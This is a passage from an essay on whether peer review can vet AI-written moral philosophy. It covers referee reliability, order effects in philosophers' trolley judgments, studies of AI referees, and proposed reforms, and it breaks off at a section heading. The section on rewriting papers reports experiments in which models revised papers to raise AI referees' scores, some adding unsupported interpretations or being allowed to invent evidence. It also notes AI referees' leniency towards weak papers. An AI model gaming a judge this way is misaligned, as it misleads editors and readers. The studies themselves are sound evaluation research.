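For instance, half of the variation that referees share might reflect a paper's quality and half might reflect polish unrelated to quality. The reliability would still be 0.34, and a researcher who looked only at agreement would notice nothing wrong. But one referee's scores would correlate with quality at only 0.41, and the average of three at 0.55. Even the average of a thousand referees could not get above 0.71.

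Referees may agree partly for reasons unrelated to the work, though the evidence is slight. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found that referees of the same gender disagreed less. Most of the effects they found were small, and shared training probably matters more in philosophy than shared gender. Still, agreement due to shared gender doesn't show that a proposal is good.

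### Nothing to check the verdict against

All of this assumes that a paper has a true quality that referees' scores could match. In mathematics, at least part of that quality is easy to define. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended and decide whether the theorem is worth proving. But researchers could use proof assistants to find out how often referees accept faulty proofs.

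Experimental scientists can repeat one another's experiments. This takes longer than peer review, and a repetition can fail for several reasons, but the result doesn't depend on whether the second team liked the original paper.

Ethics has no such check on its premises. Kauppinen writes in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that "no liquid is going to change colour" when a philosopher wrongly classifies an act as permissible. He also quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues, who argue that philosophers judging cases lack the clear, immediate feedback on mistakes that experts in many other fields learn from.

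Rini observes in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that defenders of philosophers' judgment often compare philosophers with mathematicians and physicists. We don't doubt a mathematician's sense of what is true about infinite sets just because the rest of us find them baffling. The comparison is weakest on feedback, because a mathematician with bad instincts will keep producing proofs that don't work, which is a clearer sign of error than philosophers get.

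The lack of an independent check also affects the calculations above. To measure how many pastiches referees accept, somebody has to decide which papers are pastiches, and only other philosophers can do that. They could spend a month on each paper instead of an afternoon. We would then have a useful measure of how often quick judgments match slow ones, but we still wouldn't discover the mistakes common to both.

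### How steady are philosophers' judgments?

Researchers don't need to know the right answer to test whether philosophers give the same answer when only something irrelevant changes. The best-known tests use two versions of the trolley problem. In Push, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, killing him. In Switch, the person can save the five by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.

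Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read such cases. Order affected all three groups about equally. Seventy-three per cent of philosophers who saw a Push-type case first rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw Switch first. Ethics PhDs did no better, at 75 and 50 per cent (Schwitzgebel 2011, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*).

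The order of the cases also seemed to affect whether philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Many philosophers take this to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that after both groups had read the same cases, 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first.

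In a second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and tried to eliminate the effects. They told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not detectably reduce the effects. Nor were the effects detectably smaller among participants who said they already knew the problems, had a stable opinion about them or were experts on them. Among professors specialising in ethics, 56 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equivalent when the Push-type case came first, compared with 26 per cent when Switch came first.

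The same philosophers also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Thirty-two per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the same options were described by how many would die.

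Philosophers' second answers moved towards their first ones. If the wording mattered because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, it should have had the same effect whichever case came first, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out. However, the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not recur. This time 59 per cent endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing the other case first.

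Philosophers may resist some biases better than others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings. But one of the researchers conceded in the comments that the laypeople's result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Across all five biases, the two groups did not differ significantly.

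These findings matter for peer review mainly because every referee of a paper reads the same cases in the same order. Across all participants in the 2015 study, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad and higher is worse. A paper that puts Push first may nudge both referees towards thinking that diverting the boxcar is wrong, and the editor will see two experts in agreement. The experimenters could detect the effect only because they gave different people different versions, which no journal does. An author who selects among drafts may end up with the most persuasive order without intending to exploit anybody.

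### In defence of expertise

A philosopher can be good at moral argument without having especially good intuitions. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. Philosophers may start with the same unreliable intuitions as everyone else but discard the weak ones before building a theory.

She also doubts that famous cases are a fair test. In a comment under Schwitzgebel's 2015 post, she imagines asking Peter Singer whether one can consistently save a drowning child nearby and give nothing to the distant poor. Singer would not need to work out an answer, because he has given the same one for decades. So the philosophers whose answers shifted may be the ones who had never settled on a view, and the shift is harmless as long as they don't base theories on those cases.

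Schwitzgebel answers that philosophers who said they had stable opinions shifted just as much. Rini replies that professionals don't like to call their own opinions unstable, so their reports may not identify those whose opinions are stable. This criticism of the questionnaire seems fair, but it is not evidence that steadier philosophers exist. Schwitzgebel expects that philosophers who have published many articles on trolley problems would not be swayed, and he calls the two studies "hardly decisive".

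Kauppinen argues that the experiments remove everything that makes philosophers good at judging cases. A survey respondent reads a case without knowing what question it is supposed to help answer, and has nothing at stake. Kauppinen admits that he would finish such a survey as fast as possible. A philosopher at work knows which principle the case is meant to test, compares it with similar cases, and gives less weight to uncertain reactions. Colleagues then attack the result. If someone thinks diverting the boxcar is wrong, and thinks so only because they read Push first, they will soon meet people who read Switch first.

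This is a good defence of philosophy as a whole, but a weaker defence of refereeing. A referee has more time and context than a survey respondent, but usually works alone, from a text whose author has chosen the cases. Most of the criticism Kauppinen relies on comes after publication, when other philosophers reply with cases of their own. So he gives us much more reason to trust an argument that has survived years of objections than one that two referees have accepted. When he considers other ways to test philosophers' expertise in judging cases, he suggests relying on one's own judgment of their work and adds, "If that's no good, maybe peer review!", which doesn't help us find out whether peer review works.

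### Competence, interest, defensibility or truth

Acceptance can most easily certify competence, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and the paper describes other people's views correctly. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) calls people "weak moral experts" if they can reliably draw valid conclusions from moral theories that might be correct, and "strong moral experts" if they also know which theory is correct. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but that there is no generally reliable way to tell which group has the true moral beliefs.

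Acceptance can be strong evidence that a paper is competent, though a competent paper can still be a pastiche. If 60 per cent of submissions are competent, and referees accept half of those and 5 per cent of the rest, then 94 per cent of accepted papers are competent.

Referees can also say something about whether an argument is interesting. Mintz-Woo counts judging whether an inference is new and important as part of weak expertise, so a referee who knows the literature can do it without knowing the moral truth.

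An argument is defensible if it can withstand the best objections to it. Acceptance shows that it withstood the objections two or three reviewers thought of in the time they had, which may not include the best ones. To offer an insight, a paper must be both interesting and defensible, but its conclusion may still be false, as in Kavka's case of the slave child.

Acceptance proves least about whether a paper's conclusion is true. Suppose a journal publishes one paper arguing that the doctor with a single dose must toss a coin, and a year later publishes another arguing that she need not. If the question has an answer, the journal has accepted one true conclusion and one false one. The editors have done nothing wrong, because each paper may be defensible and contain an insight. But a doctor can't learn from the papers' acceptance whether to toss the coin, so she has to compare the arguments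 herself.

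## Would AI referees judge better?

Human referees disagree with one another, miss errors and take months. A language model can referee a paper in minutes, for less than a dollar, as often as an editor likes. If it judged papers only as well as people do, journals could still use it to vet AI-written philosophy without taking up experts' time.

### How an AI referee works

The simplest way to make an AI referee is to prompt a language model with a paper and a rubric (a list of qualities to assess, such as clarity and originality) and ask for a report and a score.

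Models tend to give most papers similar scores, so researchers often ask them to read two papers and pick the better one instead. A formula then turns many such results into a ranking, as in chess. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, gives each paper a strength and assumes that a paper of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). A paper of strength 3 should beat a paper of strength 1 three times out of four.

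### Agreeing with oneself

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI referees with the NeurIPS committees. They first had a model search for a rubric whose scores predicted how often a paper would be cited in its first year. A model then wrote reports using this rubric, and a judge model made up to 20,000 comparisons between pairs of papers. They counted the top quarter of the resulting ranking as accepted. They did this with two OpenAI models and two Google models, running each twice.

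Two runs of one model, or two models from one company, disagreed on fewer papers than the NeurIPS committees had. Many pairs of models from different companies did too, but some disagreed on more papers than two lotteries would have. Two lotteries that each accept a quarter of the papers disagree on 37.5 per cent of them on average.

This last result shows why a model's consistency is weak evidence that its verdicts are valid. If two models are each consistent but their verdicts match less often than chance would predict, at least one of them is consistently wrong.

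The comparison also gives the AI an advantage. Each of the roughly 2,700 papers in the test set could be compared with others about 15 times, whereas a NeurIPS committee had three or four referees. Single AI scores are much less steady. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four models score papers three times each with the same instructions, and for 40.5 per cent of papers at least one score differed from the others.

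However, the higher the AI rated a paper in Zhao and colleagues' test, the more likely the conference was to have accepted it.

### Agreeing with human referees

Hatzel and colleagues also compared AI scores with human ones for 984 papers on language technology, using six models and five prompts. Two human referees' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.26. The best model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.28 on average across the prompts, and at 0.39 with its best prompt. This measure favors the model because it uses whichever human referee came closest, but by this measure the best models agree with a human referee about as well as another human does.

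The models did worse at giving the right score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most accurate combination of model and prompt was off by 0.65 on average. A program that gave every paper 2.5 would have been off by 0.68. No prompt worked best for all the models, so an editor could not know in advance which one to use.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, ran AI referees on 60 ICLR papers. The AI referees' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. The human referees' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.14, so a low correlation between AI and human scores was almost inevitable.

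In classical test theory, dividing the correlation between two groups by the square root of the product of the correlations within them estimates how closely the groups' shared standards match. Here that gives 0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.57. Squaring it gives 0.33, so the human referees also agree about roughly a third of what the AI referees agree about. With 60 papers the true share could be very different, but if it's close to a third, most of the AI referees' agreement reflects something that human referees don't share.

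A model can learn experts' standards, at least in part. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers, and then had models rate the same hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, and the standard methods did about as well as a coin toss at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. But a model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings picked correctly 69 per cent of the time in biology and 64 per cent in social science.

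That training used 25,139 sets of ratings. Philosophy has no comparable dataset, and a model trained on philosophers' verdicts would presumably learn their shared mistakes along with their good judgment.

### Criticisms instead of scores

An AI referee could be useful without giving a verdict. In late 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, added one AI report to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft report. It finished all the reports within a day. OpenAI donated the computing, which cost less than a dollar per paper. The reports were clearly labelled, gave no scores or recommendations, and replaced no human referee.

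The organisers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. Respondents rated the AI reports above the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reports contained more errors and focused more on minor issues. Among referees and more senior committee members, 49 per cent said the AI report had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

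The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reports judged novelty and significance badly. That is the worst weakness for vetting moral philosophy, because an insight has to be both new and significant. In a test with 783 planted errors, the AAAI system found 64 per cent overall, but only 45 per cent of those affecting a paper's significance.

Even 64 per cent is well above the third or less that medical referees found. But a language model planted these errors, and another checked whether the reports had found them, so they may have been errors of a kind that models detect easily. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

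Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, give the best evidence in AI referees' favour. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the referee had supported it. On a combined measure, an AI referee running GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human referee of each paper. About a quarter of the AI referees' criticisms raised issues that no human referee had raised.

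The AI referees could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reports averaged nearly nine, so the humans probably included more small points. The AI referees made more incorrect criticisms than the best human and often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI reports are only fluent filler.

Adding more AI referees would help less than adding more people, because AI referees repeat more of each other's objections. In the same study, two AI referees' criticisms of a paper overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two humans.

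### Rewriting a paper to please a machine

If journals used AI referees, authors could run the same models themselves and revise until the score went up. Baumann and colleagues tried this by giving a model each paper with its AI report and asking for a rewrite, at a cost of about 25 cents. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, though nobody had done any new research. Cautious words like "may" and emphatic words like "robust" were both more common in the rewritten papers, and some of the papers had new interpretations that the results did not support.

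Hatzel and colleagues were stricter. They ran ten rounds of reviewing and editing, and for comparison they also scored unedited papers again.

| Editing allowed | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Edits modelled on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

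The first row matters most, because more than a quarter of the papers got a higher score without any changes. Cosmetic editing had a real but small effect, and giving the model permission to cheat did not increase it. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that the model rarely used that permission, or that what it invented contradicted the rest of the paper.

It's also not obvious that all this counts as gaming. Zhao and colleagues ran a blinded test in which human experts compared papers with AI-revised versions that were supposed to leave the science unchanged. In 79 per cent of cases, most of the experts preferred the revised version. Either the revisions made the papers clearer or people are susceptible to the same polish too.

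Baumann and colleagues reply that human referees at least make different errors from one another. A trick that works on one human referee may fail on the next, but a rewrite that raises one model's score tends to raise another's. For philosophy, this reply seems stronger than the numbers in the table, because authors who can query the journal's own AI referee can test their drafts on it directly instead of having to simulate it.

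### When author and referee have read the same books

According to the first answer about the doctor with one dose of a drug, giving the dose to one patient without a lottery treats the other's claim as weaker. A model might write this because philosophers often say similar things about fairness and respect. A second model, trained on much the same philosophy, might accept it for the same reason, and neither would flag that it needs an argument.

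Human referees have the same problem to some extent, since they read the same journals as the authors. But they have also read different things, and one of them may have spent years thinking about a case the others have never considered.

Experiments conflict on whether models favour machine-written papers. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. The system predicted experimental results instead of running experiments. An AI referee from the same family of models scored the AI paper higher in 66 per cent of comparisons and the human paper higher in 26 per cent. Human judges did not share this preference. Li and colleagues attribute the AI referee's preference partly to the machine's prose style. They also found that the AI referee marked down human papers that discussed matters such as risk and fairness,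 which would be a serious handicap in ethics.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairings of real papers and reports. They found that referees who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general. Compared with other referees, those who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher and human-written papers only 0.25 points higher. This gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for the papers' quality, because more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

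The studies can both be right, because Sharma and colleagues mostly looked at people who had used some AI help, while Li and colleagues left people out. Sharma and colleagues also generated some reports entirely by machine, and in those, good and bad papers got much the same scores. For vetting AI-written philosophy, that is nearly as bad as favouritism, because a referee who is lenient with every weak paper will let pastiche through whoever wrote it.

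Nobody seems to have published a test of AI referees on philosophy papers. The closest may be *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), in which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin had 12 models compare everyday arguments for their logic, their rhetoric and how well they served a debate. Some models' judgments agreed only weakly with those of the researchers' reference model but matched human judgments about as well. So in judging arguments, too, models can match human judgments about equally well and still disagree with each other about which arguments are good.

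AI referees can also agree with each other while disagreeing with human experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested how well models judge replies to hateful posts, which are often short moral arguments. When two of the models compared replies for coherence, they agreed with a kappa of 0.76, far above anything reported for human referees. One of those two models had a kappa of only 0.21 with human experts on the same task. An editor who consulted both models would have seen close agreement and had little reason to suspect that experts judged the replies differently.

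### Referees who don't say they used AI

Some journals may already be relying on AI referees without knowing it. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* and its comments describe two unconfirmed cases. In the first, a PhD student received two reports from a well-known philosophy journal. One recommended rejection, while the other was detailed and encouraging and suggested substantial revisions. Months later, somebody told the student that the encouraging report read like AI. Detectors also flagged it, though the student knew that they aren't very reliable. In the second case, Daniel Weltman said in the comments that he was 95 per cent sure an AI had written one report he had received.

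If the machine wrote the kinder report, that would fit the evidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared reports on ICLR papers and found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reports by Llama, a Meta model, and in 44 of 192 by humans. Other models were less effusive.

Machine-learning conferences have better figures on referees' use of AI. Baumann and colleagues report that a detector classified 21 per cent of the 75,800 reports for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed referees to use AI, but ICML, another large conference, had some referees promise not to. ICML put hidden watermarks in the papers, caught violations in about 1 per cent of all reports, and rejected 497 submissions as a result. Among philosophers' publishers, Oxford forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, and Elsevier forbids them to use one even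 to polish their reports.

If philosophy had ICLR's rate of machine-written reports and referees used AI independently of one another, 38 per cent of papers with two reports would have at least one such report (1 − 0.79²). Suppose two human referees judge independently, each approving half of the papers that contain an insight and a fifth of the pastiches, and the editor needs both to approve. A paper with an insight is then 6.25 times as likely to be accepted as a pastiche (25 per cent against 4). Now suppose one referee secretly pastes the paper into the model that the author used to choose the best draft. That model will approve nearly everything it is given, so the ratio falls to about 2.5. Readers would still believe that two experts had independently approved the paper.

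### Narrower jobs

The philosophers in the Daily Nous discussion who had tried AI feedback on whole papers were mostly unimpressed. One, posting as marketeer, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft that ignored a major body of literature. The model missed this, raised a couple of trivial worries and declared the paper publishable after minor revisions. A colleague later pointed out an inference that needed a controversial assumption, which the model had also missed. Easwaran also got poor results with his own papers. R.R. Urmason replied that marketeer had asked too broad a question, and that models do better at specific tasks, such as extracting a section's premises and checking whether its conclusion follows. Weltman asked for actual examples.

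Urmason's suggestion fits the other evidence fairly well. Baumann and colleagues oppose automated reports but accept that AI may be suitable for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as spotting invented references. They also cite error-detection tools with false positive rates as high as 35 per cent, so false alarms are still a problem.

Models could be even more useful for finding earlier statements of an argument, because referees seldom have time to search for them. For the paper about the nurse who assigned two beds by lot, a model might suggest ten passages that distinguish having an equal chance from being able to see that one had it. A referee could dismiss nine of them in an hour and discover that the tenth makes the paper's main point. But if the model found nothing, the referee should not conclude that the argument is new.

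A model could also list each step of an argument beside the reason the author gives for it. For the first answer about the doctor, the list would show no reason beside the claim about skipping the lottery, so even a tired referee could ask whether the claim needs a defence.

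## What would have to change?

The failures described so far have different causes, so no single reform would deal with all of them. Doubling the number of referees, for example, could help a journal handle too many submissions, but it would not show how often referees accept pastiche. The table matches the main remedies to the failures they address.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
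|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how often referees accept pastiche or reject insights | Control papers | Useful in medicine, apparently untried in philosophy | Referees' time on papers written to fail |
| A bare verdict hides why a referee liked or disliked a paper | Separate questions and a restatement | Somewhat better agreement in a few studies | Longer reports |
| One or two referees make random mistakes | More referees | Mathematical, if mistakes are independent | More reports per paper |
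| Few submissions contain an insight | Limits and human sponsors | None | Favouritism, and dishonest authors escape |
| Readers can't see earlier rejections | A public register | None | Stigma and weaker anonymity |
| Nobody knows what the author contributed | Published prompts | One worked example | Up to nine hours per paper |
| Two referees can't foresee every good objection | Judgment after publication | Anecdotes from mathematics and physics | Most papers may go unread |

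### Control papers

A journal could test its referees by placing papers whose quality is already known among the submissions, much as airports test security staff by having software insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag. Some of these control papers would be pastiches or arguments with a planted flaw, like the faulty manuscripts that medical journals sent their referees. Others would be little-known human-written papers that specialists later recognised as important. The journal would publish how often its referees accepted the bad papers and rejected the good ones, and readers could replace the guesses in the earlier calculations with those rates.

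The measured acceptance rates would be imprecise. If referees accept 6 of 30 pastiches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent. If they accept 20 of 100, the range is still 13 to 29 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, referees would have to accept no more than one pastiche in 200. To be 95 per cent confident that they meet this standard, an editor would have to send out about 600 pastiches and see every one rejected, which no philosophy journal could do. An editor could therefore use control papers to find out that referees are much worse than hoped, but not to make acceptance trustworthy when nearly all submissions are empty.

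Someone also has to decide which papers are bad. Suppose an editor commissions a pastiche about lotteries, and a referee accepts it because she thinks it makes a real point. She may be right. A sincere author could have defended the hoax paper at *Hypatia*, for example.

One solution is to write controls in pairs. In the first version of a paper about the nurse who assigned two beds by lot, the author distinguishes having an equal chance from being able to see that one had it, and bases the conclusion on that distinction. In the second version, the author uses the two phrases interchangeably but reaches the same conclusion. The versions otherwise match word for word, and different referees read each. People then only have to agree that the second version is worse than the first, which is much easier than agreeing on how good the paper is. If referees accept both versions equally often, they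 aren't responding to the distinction. Mahoney's study of psychology referees had the same design, except that his versions differed in their results.

Pairs don't help with whole papers that are dull or empty. For those, the journal could ask several specialists to spend a week on each candidate and keep only the papers they agree about. This would remove the hardest cases, so the published error rates would be lower than referees' error rates on ordinary submissions.

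Referees may also recognise the originals, as happened in Peters and Ceci's study, and then they are no longer judging the paper. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, mention a report that leading economics journals had turned down papers that became classics, some of them by Nobel laureates. Those papers would be useless as controls, because any economist would know them. Even an obscure paper is a poor control if it was influential, because other philosophers will have repeated its argument and a referee could correctly say that the point is familiar. The best candidates are probably papers that a few specialists admire and few others have read, such as new translations of work in a language most referees don't know. The editor should still ask referees, after they give their verdicts, whether they had met the argument before.

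Language models make this harder, because a model may well have been trained on both the obscure paper and the later praise for it. An AI referee could then recommend acceptance because of the praise. Even a model that can't name the paper may have been trained on it. Controls for AI referees therefore have to be new, which rules out papers that have had years to become admired. They can also be used only until someone posts them online, because later models may then be trained on them.

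Referees might reasonably resent spending a day on something written to be worthless. Sakana AI's researchers held back their rejected manuscripts for this reason. A journal could pay its referees for the extra work, get their consent when they join its pool and tell them afterwards which papers were controls. Control papers could make referees warier of everybody, as Levy feared hoaxes would. But referees who already expect AI-written submissions would probably not become much more suspicious if one paper in twenty were a control.

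### Asking for more than a verdict

Suppose two referees recommend rejecting Kavka's paper about the child conceived to be a slave. One has found a step that doesn't follow. The other thinks the argument is worthless because the parents obviously wrong the child. But the paper is worth publishing because its argument conflicts with that judgment.

A journal could ask for separate answers instead:

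1. Restate the argument in numbered steps, and give the page on which the author makes each one.
2. What is the new reason, distinction or case?
3. Who has made the point before, and where did you look?
4. Which step is weakest?
5. How confident were you in the premises and the conclusion before you read the paper, and how confident are you now?

The restatement is the most useful of these for AI-written work. It would have helped the referee who read an argument of her own into the sentence about "a share of the drug". If she had been asked for a page number, she would have looked for where the author uses the argument and found a page that contradicts it. She would then have known that the argument was her own, even if she still liked it.

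An editor can also compare two referees' restatements of the paper's argument. If the referees have reconstructed different arguments, the paper may be unclear, or each referee may have supplied an argument that the paper lacks. Such a difference can't be an automatic reason for rejection, because scholars have produced incompatible reconstructions of Kant's arguments for two centuries.

The last question lets a referee report that her confidence in a conclusion rose from 5 to 15 per cent, or that she no longer believes one of the premises, without endorsing the paper's thesis. The accuracy of her answer depends on her memory and candour. A persuasive pastiche can also change people's minds, so an editor should read this answer together with the one about the weakest step.

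The best direct evidence about structured forms comes from a trial that the publisher Elsevier began in August 2022, in which referees at 220 journals received nine questions about each paper. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) examined 107 of the papers, from 23 of the journals. The two referees made exactly the same recommendation for 41 per cent of these papers, compared with 31 per cent at the same journals in 2019–2021. The questions also directed referees to topics they tend to skip. About half of the referees also pasted in a traditional report, which typically covered only four of the nine topics.

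The trial was not randomised, so something else may have changed at those journals, and Mehmani works for Elsevier. The answers to individual questions are more worrying for philosophy. Referees agreed most about a paper's structure and flow, which is the quality language models can most easily supply. They agreed at least partly about it 72 per cent of the time, but only 53 per cent of the time about whether the paper's conclusions were supported.

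Other evidence is mixed. *A scoping review on biomedical journal peer review guides for reviewers* cites a study by Strayhorn and colleagues in which a standard checklist increased agreement. But in *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist*, 88 people used a detailed checklist to assess the methods of 75 health studies, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below 0.40 for 61 per cent of the items. Kappa was low partly because many items needed subjective judgment. Raters still gave the same answer more than 80 per cent of the time on most items. Kappa could be low despite this agreement because raters tended to choose the same option for every study. If all referees answer yes to "Is the argument clear?" for every paper, they agree perfectly, but their answers don't help the editor tell the papers apart.

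Explaining to referees what each rating means may help a little. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of grant proposals. Those who watched a training video used the rating scale more accurately and agreed with each other more, even if they were experienced referees. A philosophy journal could easily make a similar video explaining what "minor revisions" means. But the video in the study taught professors to use a scale, and philosophers mostly disagree about the arguments.

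Hesselberg and colleagues studied Norwegian grant applications and found that the habits of particular referees explained only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so they doubt that retraining individuals will achieve much. They expect only incremental improvement from clearer criteria and more structured forms. For philosophy, the stronger reason to use a structured form is that it gives an editor specific answers to check against the paper, rather than a bare verdict.

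### More referees

Arvan and colleagues argue that large numbers of readers will judge papers better than a few referees can. Their starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about juries that decide by majority vote. It has three conditions:

- The question has a correct answer.
- The jurors' votes are statistically independent.
- On average, a juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

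If these conditions hold, adding referees makes the majority more likely to be right. Suppose each referee is right with probability *p*. The majority of a panel of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 65 per cent if *p* is 0.6. With five referees the probability is 68 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the panel grows.

Referees do more than vote, so Arvan and colleagues prove two related results. The first is about numerical scores. The average of *n* independent scores has 1/*n* of the variance of a single score. The second also takes account of referees' reasons. Referees value somewhat different qualities in a paper (some want more caution in drawing conclusions, for example, and others less), and these differences cancel out as long as they aren't biased in the same direction overall.

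The theorems' conditions are hard to satisfy in the cases that matter here. Whether a paper contains an insight may well have a correct answer, but referees also have to be better than chance at finding it for the kind of paper in question. A referee could judge 60 per cent of all papers correctly but only 40 per cent of the most skilful pastiches. For those pastiches, a majority of three such referees is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 32 per cent, so adding referees makes the journal more likely to accept them.

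Referees' mistakes are also not independent. Suppose each referee accepts a fifth of all pastiches. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will accept only 6 per cent. If instead one pastiche in ten fools every referee, and their other mistakes are independent, a majority of five will accept 11 per cent, and adding more referees cannot bring that below 10 per cent. Referees who secretly consult the same language model will share mistakes in this way.

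Arvan and colleagues recognize that their case depends on experts judging independently. They argue that experts form their own opinions and enjoy contesting one another's, and that people can influence each other without ruining the result if each adds some insight of their own. They also point to prediction markets in which researchers bet on whether published experiments will replicate. Traders can see one another's opinions through the price, yet the markets do at least as well as private surveys. This is encouraging, but traders eventually learn whether an experiment replicated, while reviewers of a moral argument have no comparable result to learn from.

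Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, offers a counterexample by modelling a scientific community in which established researchers favour work that fits their own. As the jury of reviewers grows, the chance of publishing a truly revolutionary idea approaches zero. This is because a small jury might happen to consist of people open to such an idea, whereas a large one will reliably represent the profession. A thousand eighteenth-century referees would have been no more likely than two to accept Bentham's argument.

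Still, going from two or three referees to five would remove some random error. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) point out that real panels are too small for results about enormous juries to matter. In many of their simulations, adding referees worked better than adding chairs who decide how much weight each referee deserves. But *BJPS* editors may already send twenty invitations to find enough referees, and moving from three reports to five means two thirds more work for every paper. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that funders would need between 6 and 15 referees for each application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers usually call good.

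### Limits and sponsors

Adding referees can't do much about a large number of empty papers. Editors could instead try to require some of the effort that once kept such papers from reaching them.

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should consider excellent AI-written papers, because they think journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy. They imagine a man, Bob, who wakes up to find he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. They say the journal should publish the paper if referees accept it, however little credit Bob deserves. But they would require at least one human sponsor for each AI-written submission. In their example, two logicians ask a model to survey and categorise a large literature in an original way. The logicians check the manuscript and its citations as carefully as they would their own work, and submit it only if they can vouch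 for it.

They also recommend a limit on numbers and suggest four possible rules:

- A journal reviews only so many AI-written papers a year.
- A philosopher may sponsor only one a year.
- Each paper needs at least three sponsors.
- Anybody who sponsors a paper at a journal may not submit their own work there for a year.

These rules would have different effects on the base rate. If a journal reviews only the first fifty AI-written papers it receives, it saves its referees' time, but the share of papers with an insight stays the same. A philosopher who can sponsor only one paper a year has a reason to pick the best of many. One who must give up a chance to publish their own work has a reason to sponsor only a very good paper. The last rule therefore comes closest to replacing the effort that writing a paper used to take. It might also deter nearly everyone from sponsoring, because a sponsor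 gets less credit than an author and takes much of the blame.

Some critics object that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a bad paper. Eva and colleagues answer that the sponsor and the editors can take responsibility, and that journals already publish work by people who have since died. That seems a good answer for errors and fake references. But a sponsor may sincerely vouch for an empty argument, so sponsorship raises the base rate of good submissions only if sponsors are good judges. Finding three sponsors would also be easy for a well-connected professor and hard for an outsider, which would bring back some of the favouritism that blinded review was meant to remove.

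The most serious difficulty is that the rules apply only to people who admit to using a model. Somebody who submits thirty AI-written papers under their own name needs no sponsor and faces no limit. A journal could avoid this by limiting every author's submissions, whether a person or a model wrote them. That would hardly affect honest philosophers, since few finish more than two or three papers a year.

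### A register of submissions and rejections

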